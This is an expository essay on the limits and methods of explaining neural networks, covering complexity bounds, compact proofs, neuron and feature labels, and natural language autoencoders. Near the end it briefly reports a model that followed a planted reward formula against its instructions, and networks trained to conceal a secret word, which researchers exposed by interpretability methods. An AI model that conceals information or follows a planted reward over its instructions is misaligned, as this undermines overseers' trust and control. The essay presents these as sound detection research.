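A rule that takes 20 bits (ones and zeros) and answers with a single bit can always be stated as a table of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, answers, one for each possible input. Most such rules have no description much shorter than that, because the table can be filled in 2 to the power of 1,048,576 different ways, and there are far fewer strings of bits much shorter than the table. Fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. In ordinary characters at seven bits each, a typical rule takes about 150,000 characters to state, whatever language one invents for the purpose.

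But "Is the number of ones odd?" is also one of these rules, and it takes 26 characters, or 182 bits.

A small network can compute whether a 20-bit input contains an odd number of ones. It has one layer of 20 neurons, numbered from 0 to 19, between its input and its output. Each neuron adds up the input bits, subtracts its own number and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output neuron takes the first of these results, subtracts twice the second, adds twice the third, and so on. If the input contains three ones, the neurons pass on 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With four ones, the output is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The network contains 440 numbers, which take up about 7,000 bits at 16 bits each, but simpler descriptions of it exist. The question of whether the number of ones is odd has only behavioural faithfulness, because it specifies the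 right outputs but not the steps. The steps can also be described in much less than 7,000 bits, as this paragraph has more or less done.

Typical rules are also useless to anyone who trains networks. You can't predict the answer for one input from the answers for others, so a network could only memorise them. A network that does well on inputs it wasn't trained on must have learned some regularity, and a regularity makes a shorter description possible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) bases its account of how to explain networks on this link. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the mechanisms inside trained networks.) The paper defines structure as compressibility, meaning that one can write down the process behind some observations in fewer bits than the observations themselves.

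A complete explanation can be long even when the regularity is simple. Suppose the rule is the one about odd numbers, except that it gives the opposite answer for 100 inputs chosen at random. Listing the exceptions takes at least about 1,475 bits, roughly eight times the length of the original question. Without the list, the short question gives the right answer for 99.99 per cent of inputs. Whether that is good enough depends on what the exceptions are. If they are the patients who react badly to a drug, Rudin's complaint applies in full.

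### The shortest program

The length of an explanation in English is a vague measure, because it depends on what the reader already knows. Mathematicians instead use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a program of about sixty characters can print it. A string of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because one can add a translator to the front of any program. No method can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A short program proves that a string's complexity is low, but such a program may exist even if nobody has found it.

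A system can have a short, complete description and still be hard to predict. The digits of pi look random, yet a short program can print as many of them as one likes. Someone with that program still can't say what the 70,000th digit is without running it for a while. The heater with the delay had the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody could foresee the swings from its exact one-line rule.

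### An inequality about explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use Kolmogorov complexity to prove that if an environment is complex and a network performs well in it, an explanation of the network can't be both short and completely faithful. They use shortness as a stand-in for understandability, which has no good mathematical definition. A short explanation can still be baffling, but a person can't use one that is too long to read.

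Their definition of complete faithfulness is strict. Many networks choose their outputs partly at random, so the behaviour to be explained is a set of probabilities. An explanation is completely faithful if some fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone asks. For an input x and an output y, the theorem is then:

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

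Q(y|x) is the probability that the network gives y for input x. The first term is small if the network performs well, meaning that it gives the correct output a high probability. If logarithms are to base 2, a probability of 1/8 makes this term 3 bits. The explanation of how the network behaves on x is e, its length in characters is |e|, and L is the largest number of bits one character can take up. On the right, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The constant c is the same for every network, input and output. It is negative, so it weakens the requirement a little.

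The surprisal of the right answer under the network plus the length of the explanation can't be much less than the complexity of that answer. This bound also holds on average over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program for producing y. Anyone who can calculate the probabilities can also give every output a code, with short codes for likely outputs and long codes for unlikely ones. The code for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder therefore make up a program that produces y from x, so their total length must be at least that of the shortest such program. The remaining term is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

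Suppose the shortest program for some answer has 1,000 bits and the network gives that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Ignoring c, the explanation needs at least about 780 bits, or 112 characters. Suzuki and Wang think that the complexity of language and images is unavoidable, and that nobody will accept bad performance or unreadable explanations. They conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness, explain only the parts that matter for a given use, and regulate AI on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

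### What the inequality rules out

An explanation of 112 characters is short, and for most answers the inequality can't require one much longer. A program can always contain the output and print it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a single input, the inequality can therefore require an explanation at most about as long as the output. The table assumes seven bits per character and ignores the small terms.

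| Output | Length in bits | Most that the inequality could require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | less than one character |
| One of 1,000 names of objects | 10 | one or two characters |
| A reply of 300 words | about 11,800 | about 1,700 characters |
| A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels | about 1.6 million | about 225,000 characters |

So the theorem rules out nothing for a network that labels photographs one at a time. For a written reply, it could require an explanation as long as the reply, which is short enough for people to read. In practice it will require less, because many replies to the same question are acceptable and the network spreads its probability over them. If a reply has a complexity of 700 bits and the network gives it a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, the theorem requires only about 100 bits of explanation, or a dozen characters.

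The definition of an explanation here is also rather odd. Suppose a network always gives the same reply to a certain question. The description "It replies as follows", followed by a copy of the reply, is completely faithful by the definition because one can work out the probability of every output from it, yet it explains nothing. So for a single input, the theorem is mostly about how much an answer can be shortened.

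Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that the network's surprise might account for all of the complexity. They reply with an environment that has only one input, for which the right output is always the same long, patternless string. A perfect network has no surprise, so the explanation has to include the whole string. This proves that the two quantities can differ by any amount, but it is a poor guide to language because the network has only memorized a string.

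The argument becomes much stronger if we apply it to many inputs at once. We can treat a list of questions as one input and the list of answers as one output. An explanation of the whole network has to cover this case too, so it can't be much shorter than the complexity of all the answers together, minus the network's total surprise.

Imagine a network that gives the right birthday for each of 100,000 people. Specifying a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits, and nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a completely faithful explanation of the network has to contain about 850,000 bits, or about 120,000 characters. Large language models reproduce an enormous number of such arbitrary facts, which seems a better reason than the theorem's original form to think that they have no short and complete explanation. But readers seem to lose nothing if the explanation leaves the birthdays out.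 "It looks up the date stored for that name" could be a correct account of the mechanism, and anyone who wants a particular date can query the network.

A complete explanation of a language model could in principle be far shorter than its weights. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, amounts to 56 billion bits. A person reading without a break would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take 14 years. The record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. The weights are therefore useless as something to read. How much shorter an explanation could be depends on how complex the world's questions and answers are, which nobody can calculate. Suzuki and Wang admit that it is only a hypothesis that no short program could do what language models do. Their evidence is that text generation worked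 badly before large models. This shows that people hadn't found a short program, but one might still exist.

The inequality also covers a network's internal steps if we count its activations as part of the output. This makes the output very long and raises the limit in the table. An account with complete explanatory faithfulness gives every activation exactly, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces those activations from the input. Much of that length may describe small irregularities in the weights that don't noticeably affect any answer.

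Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. But if one can calculate probabilities from an approximate explanation, the explanation is itself a predictor, and their inequality applies to it as it would to any network. A short explanation must therefore predict badly, on average, wherever the answers are much more complex than the explanation is long. However, Suzuki and Wang also prove in an appendix that a short description can do almost as well as the exact probabilities in an environment, even when those need an arbitrarily long description. This is because the extra length may consist of tiny corrections to rare outputs. The rule with 100 exceptions is a simple case.

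### The full record, and a conjecture

The full record of a network's computation on one input is already a complete account of its steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation". They describe it as trivial but point out that it is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had something similar in mind when they argued that complexity never makes anything unexplainable.

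Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider it a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. In the network for odd numbers, the record for an input with three ones contains 420 multiplications and ends in 1. It doesn't show that the network counts, and it proves nothing about the other 1,048,575 inputs. Together, the records for all the inputs would be a complete proof of the network's behaviour, but they would be much longer than the table of answers.

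Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people can understand neural networks, and they state this hope as a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

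Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for the conjecture. They also limit it to systems within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave others to define that class, so it is hard to say yet what would refute the conjecture. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison doesn't help much, because a person with pencil and paper can already simulate any network, given enough time, by doing the multiplications. That produces the full record, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rightly consider unilluminating.

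They say the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not grow with the number of possible inputs. This rules out both the weights and the table of answers as explanations, but it is a weak condition. A length equal to the number of weights to the power 0.9 would meet it, and a network with 7 billion weights would still need an explanation of about 700 million bits.

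The conjecture doesn't conflict with the inequality, because the conjecture is only about the important part of what a network has learned, while the inequality is about all of it. A list of 100,000 birthdays is too long to learn, yet a child could understand every entry. The two could conflict only if the important part were itself long and patternless. Von Neumann suspected something like this about vision, and nobody has shown that he was wrong.

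### Describing the training instead

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording proposed in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that researchers should look for the short description in the code that specifies a network and how it learns, rather than in the trained network. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects. The code gives the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the objective (what counts as a good output) and the learning rule (how to adjust the weights after each example). After training, the network's millions of weights hold knowledge about thousands of kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording think we understand such networks far better through the code than through the weights. They conjecture that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would do well to study how brains develop and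 learn.

The program that trains a network can be a compressed description of it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned only by playing against itself, without human games. In principle, the rules of Go, the training code and the starting point for the random numbers make up a program that produces all of the network's millions of weights. By Kolmogorov's measure, the trained network is then fairly simple, and so are its moves.

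But nobody could use this description to explain why the network made a certain move without repeating the whole training and then looking at the weights again. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include a program's running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their result. So a complete description can be short and still useless for most questions about the finished network.

Explaining a network that learns from photographs poses a further difficulty, because what it learns depends on the photographs. The same hundred lines of code could produce a network that responds to wolves or one that responds to snow. Lillicrap and Kording's description explains why networks of this type become able to recognise anything at all, and it leaves out very little that is relevant to that question. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular network also needs to know what that network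 learned.

### Proofs that get shorter

Jason Gross and colleagues found a way to measure how much an explanation of a particular network achieves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they used explanations to prove that a network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every input, but understanding how the network works makes shortcuts possible.

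In the network for odd numbers, the 20 weights into each neuron are all equal, so the output can depend only on how many ones the input contains, not on where they are. After checking the 400 weights, one needs to run the network on only 21 inputs, one for each number of ones from 0 to 20, instead of on all 1,048,576. The insight that the network counts ones therefore makes the proof thousands of times shorter. If the insight were false, the check on the weights would fail.

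Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 already give about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies with the help of a computer, tried them on networks from 151 training runs, and recorded how much computation each proof needed and how high an accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the mechanism more faithfully gave better guarantees.

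An explanation can leave things out, but the proof limits how much harm the omissions do, which addresses part of Rudin's worry.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The weights of a trained network are never as tidy as in the example. Suppose each of the 400 weights is off by up to 0.001 in no particular pattern. To keep the proof short, one has to assume that all the errors push the output in the same direction. The output is then guaranteed to be on the correct side of one half only for inputs with at most 15 ones, which make up 99.4 per cent of inputs. If the errors are twice as large, the limit falls to 10 ones and the guarantee covers only 59 per cent of inputs. Yet random errors of that size would mostly cancel, and would typically move the output by less than 0.05. The network would almost certainly still be right every time, but proving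 it would require going through the errors individually, which would make the proof long.

A later study obtained a smaller saving on a harder task. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks that had learned to take two rearrangements of five objects and give the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn. They used their explanation to build a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. When they tried to build proofs on earlier explanations of the same kind of network, they got no useful guarantee, although those explanations had looked convincing.

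In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a promising approach because they reward many of the qualities philosophers look for in a theory. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.) But the networks in both studies are tiny. A larger network has more small errors that add up, so its guarantees will probably be weaker unless somebody can show with little computation that the errors cancel.

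## Verbal labels for neurons, judged by prediction

The compact proofs cover only tiny networks. In larger ones, researchers often give a single neuron a verbal label, a short description of what it responds to. A label such as "days of the week" leaves out every weight, but researchers can test it by using it to predict when the neuron will be active and comparing those predictions with the neuron's actual activity.

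### Scoring a label

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write verbal labels for the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019, and to check those labels. They reported the results in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

The team ran GPT-2 on a large collection of texts and recorded each neuron's activation at every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the excerpts that had excited it most, together with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote a label. Then they gave GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts without the activations, and it had to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations:

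r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here sᵢ is the predicted activation at token i, aᵢ is the actual one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they do no better than chance.

Suppose the label is "days of the week", but the neuron really responds only to Wednesdays.

| | Meet | me | Wednesday | or | Thursday |
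|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 4 and 1.6. The sum on top is 48 and the square root below is about 78.4, so the score is 0.61. If the last word had been "later" instead of "Thursday", the same label would have scored a perfect 1. (Predicting 10 where the neuron gave 8 would cost nothing, because a correlation ignores scale.)

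The choice of test text matters because most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. The team therefore scored each label on five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, although OpenAI describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that scores fell sharply when OpenAI tried to explain larger networks.

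One reason for the low scores is that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore also searched for directions in the activations that GPT-4 could describe well. In the one layer they compared, these directions averaged 0.718 and single neurons 0.147. But the team had adjusted the directions to raise the score, so the higher average doesn't show that the network uses those directions.

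Bills and his colleagues also had a stricter test. While GPT-2 ran, they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. They compared this with the change from always using the neuron's average activation. If the predictions change the output by 0.03 and the average changes it by 0.10, the ablation score is 1 − 0.03/0.10 = 0.7. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

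*NeuronScope* (2026), a more recent labelling system, uses the same correlation to measure what it calls the faithfulness of a label. In the terms used so far, this is behavioural faithfulness for one neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences, and a label could score 1 without specifying which.

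### The sentence and its reader

The label "days of the week" contains no rule for calculating a neuron's activation. GPT-4 produces the numbers, so only the label and GPT-4 together form a model that can be run. This makes it unclear whether the predictions come from the label or from GPT-4.

The label is 16 characters long, but GPT-4 supplies the names of the seven days and their abbreviations, and determines whether the Friday in *Robinson Crusoe* counts. Explaining how it determines this requires explaining GPT-4, which is much harder than explaining GPT-2. But anyone who can multiply and subtract will get the same temperatures from the equation for the heater with a delay, even if they know nothing about heating.

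Changing the reader can change a label's score. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) labelled neurons in networks that classify photographs, and used a separate network trained on images and text as the reader. This reader had trouble with words such as "leporid", a category that includes rabbits, so an accurate label containing that word could still score badly.

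A wrong label can also score well if the same network writes and reads the labels. The network may make the same mistake in both roles, or even use a code that means nothing to people, so Oikarinen and Weng recommend using two different networks. Bills's team used GPT-4 for both roles, but they checked that people also preferred the labels with higher scores, which makes such a code less likely.

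The label clearly contributes to the score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded labels while keeping the reader and the test texts the same. In the two networks they studied, 86 and 93 per cent of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between the features and the rest came from the rewording, so the reader was evidently responding to what the labels meant.

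It seems that a neuron's verbal label points to a pattern the reader can already recognise, and the reader uses that pattern to predict the neuron's activity. If so, the method can work only when the reader has a suitable concept. OpenAI acknowledges that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't have words for.

### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned OpenAI's labels into exact claims. They treated a label as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001" and so on, as well as phrases such as "the year before 2002". The claim is that the neuron is active on every string in the set and on nothing else. Even this takes a decision, because "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves. (Huang and colleagues included them.)

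Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each label, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. On average, 64 per cent of these strings excited the label's neuron, which is the label's precision. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for strings that excited the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. It covered 50 per cent, which is the label's recall.

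A real neuron labeled "days of the week" behaved rather like the invented one. It was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

As a control, Huang and colleagues paired neurons with labels that belonged to other neurons, and a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.56 to zero. So the labels carry information about their neurons, but much less than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

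The scores were too high because ten excerpts rarely contain the cases that would expose a mistake. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

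Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This makes the recall figure rather harsh, because OpenAI had claimed only that the best labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. But the same rule makes the precision figure lenient. If a label covers "Thursday" and the neuron's activation there isn't above zero, the label is wrong however "active" is defined.

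Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons have the effects their labels suggest. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. Suppose an experimenter runs it on this sentence, but gives one neuron the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, GPT-2 should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps in tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept and had high scores. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. Only the labels about numbers did better.

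Choosing neurons by their measured activity on the relevant words worked far better than choosing them by their labels. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect. So the network contains neurons that matter for these tasks, but the labels failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the behaviour. If hundreds of neurons jointly produce a behaviour, a label can correctly describe when one of them is active even though changing that neuron has no noticeable effect.

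Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say what "mentions of pizza and related food items" excludes. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. Psychologists' verbal theories have the same defect, and Huang and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to write the explanations in a formal language such as a programming language.

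### Labels as weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a short list of weighted concepts, such as 3 × dog + 1 × pet, so that part of the prediction can be calculated. They predict the neuron's activation for a photograph by estimating the probability that the photograph shows each concept, multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results. For a dog on a lead, with probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.8 for "pet", the prediction is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.5. For a goldfish in a bowl, the probabilities might be 0 for "dog" and 0.9 for "pet", which gives a prediction of 0.9.

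They had found that a neuron's strongest activations account for little of what it does. In a network called ResNet-50, they set each neuron to zero in turn and measured the effect on the network's answers. The 0.2 per cent of photographs that excited a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, yet earlier methods based their labels on about that many photographs or fewer. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also, more weakly, to dog-like animals, which the earlier methods missed.

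To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng had a network estimate how likely each of several thousand candidate concepts was to be present in each photograph. They then fitted a sum of at most ten concepts to the neuron's activations and scored the result by correlation on 10,000 new photographs.

| Test on ResNet-50 | Best earlier method | Weighted concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.187 | 0.377 |
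| Ablation score | 0.02 | 0.073 |

The correlation doubled and the ablation score more than tripled, but both are still low. A correlation of 0.377 accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the test covers the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng fitted their sums to that whole range, while the earlier methods were designed to describe only the highest activations.

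The weights supply quantities that an ordinary label leaves out, so the reader can use simple arithmetic to combine the concepts instead of guessing. The reader, whether a person or a machine, still has to recognise each concept, for example by judging how likely a photograph is to show a dog.

### Labels for learned features

Researchers now mostly label features instead of neurons. They find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the larger language models of that year could require labels for hundreds of millions of features or more.

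The scores for individual labels are unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring with a new random sample of example texts, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance. In the smaller of their two networks, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so one can put some trust in an average over many features, but not in one label's score on a few texts.

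An average that counts every feature equally can also mislead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features responsible for the most activation tend to be the hardest to interpret.

Labelling by example requires running the network on a huge collection of text for every new autoencoder. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write the label from the feature's direction alone. They add the direction to the activations of Gemma 3, an open language model with 27 billion weights, while it reads a fixed request for an explanation. They then train its later layers to produce a label that other researchers had already derived from example texts. (Another group has trained descriptions by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from them.)

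SAEVerbalizer was trained on 48,000 examples and then labelled features it had not seen. A language model judged whether these labels agreed with the existing ones. They agreed for 52.3 per cent of features sampled from the whole list, and for 56.1 per cent when Meng and colleagues kept only features whose existing labels met a stricter standard. Agreement was 80.5 per cent for features near the start of the list, which the autoencoder's training had favoured. Before training, Gemma's labels agreed for between 1.2 and 2.5 per cent of features. For features from a much later layer, a version of the labeller trained on half as many examples produced labels that agreed for only about a quarter of features in the two wider samples.

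This test compares the new labels with existing ones, without using the new labels to predict activations. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because the existing labels are also guesses from example texts. Sometimes the new label looks better. One feature's existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever". In the texts that activated the feature most strongly, the activation always peaked on the word "forever".

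### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to living neurons. They studied 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and 205 in V4, a later visual area. For each neuron they had a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings from the animal to predict that neuron's response to any picture.

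They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and picked the 15 that excited each neuron most. The language model Gemini wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and condensed the 15 captions into a label, such as one about a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye. For neurons with enough background activity, it wrote a second label from the 15 photographs that suppressed them most. An image generator drew new pictures from the labels. A computer then searched for the best rotation, size and position of each picture, and the twin predicted the neuron's response.

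A picture passed if the neuron's predicted response to it was stronger (or, for suppression, weaker) than the response to 95 per cent of natural photographs. The table gives the share of neurons with at least one passing picture. The control ran the same search with random photographs.

| Area and effect | Pictures drawn from labels | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1% | 8.8% |
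| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% |

These results are impressive, but the test resembles Huang and colleagues' precision without the recall. Because only the best picture had to succeed, the test shows that something fitting the label excites the neuron. It does not show that the label covers everything that does. The same twin also chose the original photographs and judged the new pictures, which Lad and colleagues did not show to a monkey. If a twin is wrong about its neuron, the label may describe the twin rather than the neuron.

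They also measured how much information was lost by describing the photographs in words. For every pair of neurons, they compared how alike the neurons' responses were with how alike their favourite photographs were, as measured by a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. They did the same with the captions and the labels, using a network for text. In V4, the correlation with the similarity of the neurons' responses was 0.52 for the photographs and 0.36 for both the captions and the labels. In V1, it was 0.62 for the photographs, 0.51 for the captions and 0.23 for the labels.

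Part of this loss is due to the text network that reads the labels. The pictures drawn from the V4 labels had a correlation of 0.43 with the neurons, higher than the labels did. The image generator had only the text, so the labels presumably already contained the extra information, and the text network failed to extract it.

The greater loss in V1 makes sense, because its neurons respond to stripes and edges at particular angles and spacings, which a phrase like "fine diagonal stripes" doesn't quantify. Neuroscientists already describe V1 neurons well with an equation called a Gabor function, which specifies the angle, width and position of a small striped patch. They have found no equation that works as generally for V4, so a verbal description has weaker alternatives there.

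## Verbal descriptions judged by rebuilding the network's state

A neuron's label summarises what that neuron responds to across many texts, but a researcher who wants to know why a network gave one odd answer needs a description of what the whole network represents at a particular point in a particular text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, introduced a way to produce such descriptions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

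### From an activation to text and back

The method uses two altered copies of the network. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation from a single layer in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers that should be close to the original activation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed form. Here the compressed form is English text, so the pair is called a natural language autoencoder.

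Write h for an activation, z for the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) for the activation that the reconstructor rebuilds from the description. Training reduces the loss:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The double bars with the square mean that one subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The team scales every activation to length 1 beforehand. To report the result, they compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

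FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 if the reconstructor rebuilds every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example.

| Activation | Rebuilt from the description | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 |

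The average error is 0.24. The average activation, (0.5, 0.5), is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each of the two activations, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. If the second activation had been rebuilt as accurately as the first, the FVE would be 0.84.

This reconstruction test scores a description by how well a reconstructor can rebuild the original activation from it. It resembles OpenAI's test for labels, except that the reconstructor must recover the whole activation instead of one neuron's activity. The team trains the reconstructor by correcting its numbers directly. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to the most accurate reconstructions.

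### Why the text is readable

The loss does not require the description to be readable or true, so a string of gibberish would score perfectly if the reconstructor had learned to decode it.

The team therefore starts with a separate training stage. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write such a list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main stage penalises the verbaliser for moving far from how it wrote after the first stage, and the FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

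In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. So people can read the descriptions because the verbaliser began by imitating another language model's guesses about what a network might represent. Even with both safeguards, the writing gets steadily worse during training.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

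To test whether this mattered, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two rebuilt activations and added it to the network's real activation at the line break. The network then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

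The edit worked about half the time. A strong enough edit removed "rabbit", but some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older network, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the choice of rhyme.

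In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The team edited descriptions of one activation so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and added the resulting difference to the network. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change. But the result is fragile, and the team could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

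The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the text contained any obvious hint of it. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated questions in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took networks that had learned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the activations of the original networks, and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the networks.

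### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For one passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the network's input text. Claims about the general theme were correct 64 per cent of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28 per cent, and claims about details 24 per cent.

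Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so the team recommends looking for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

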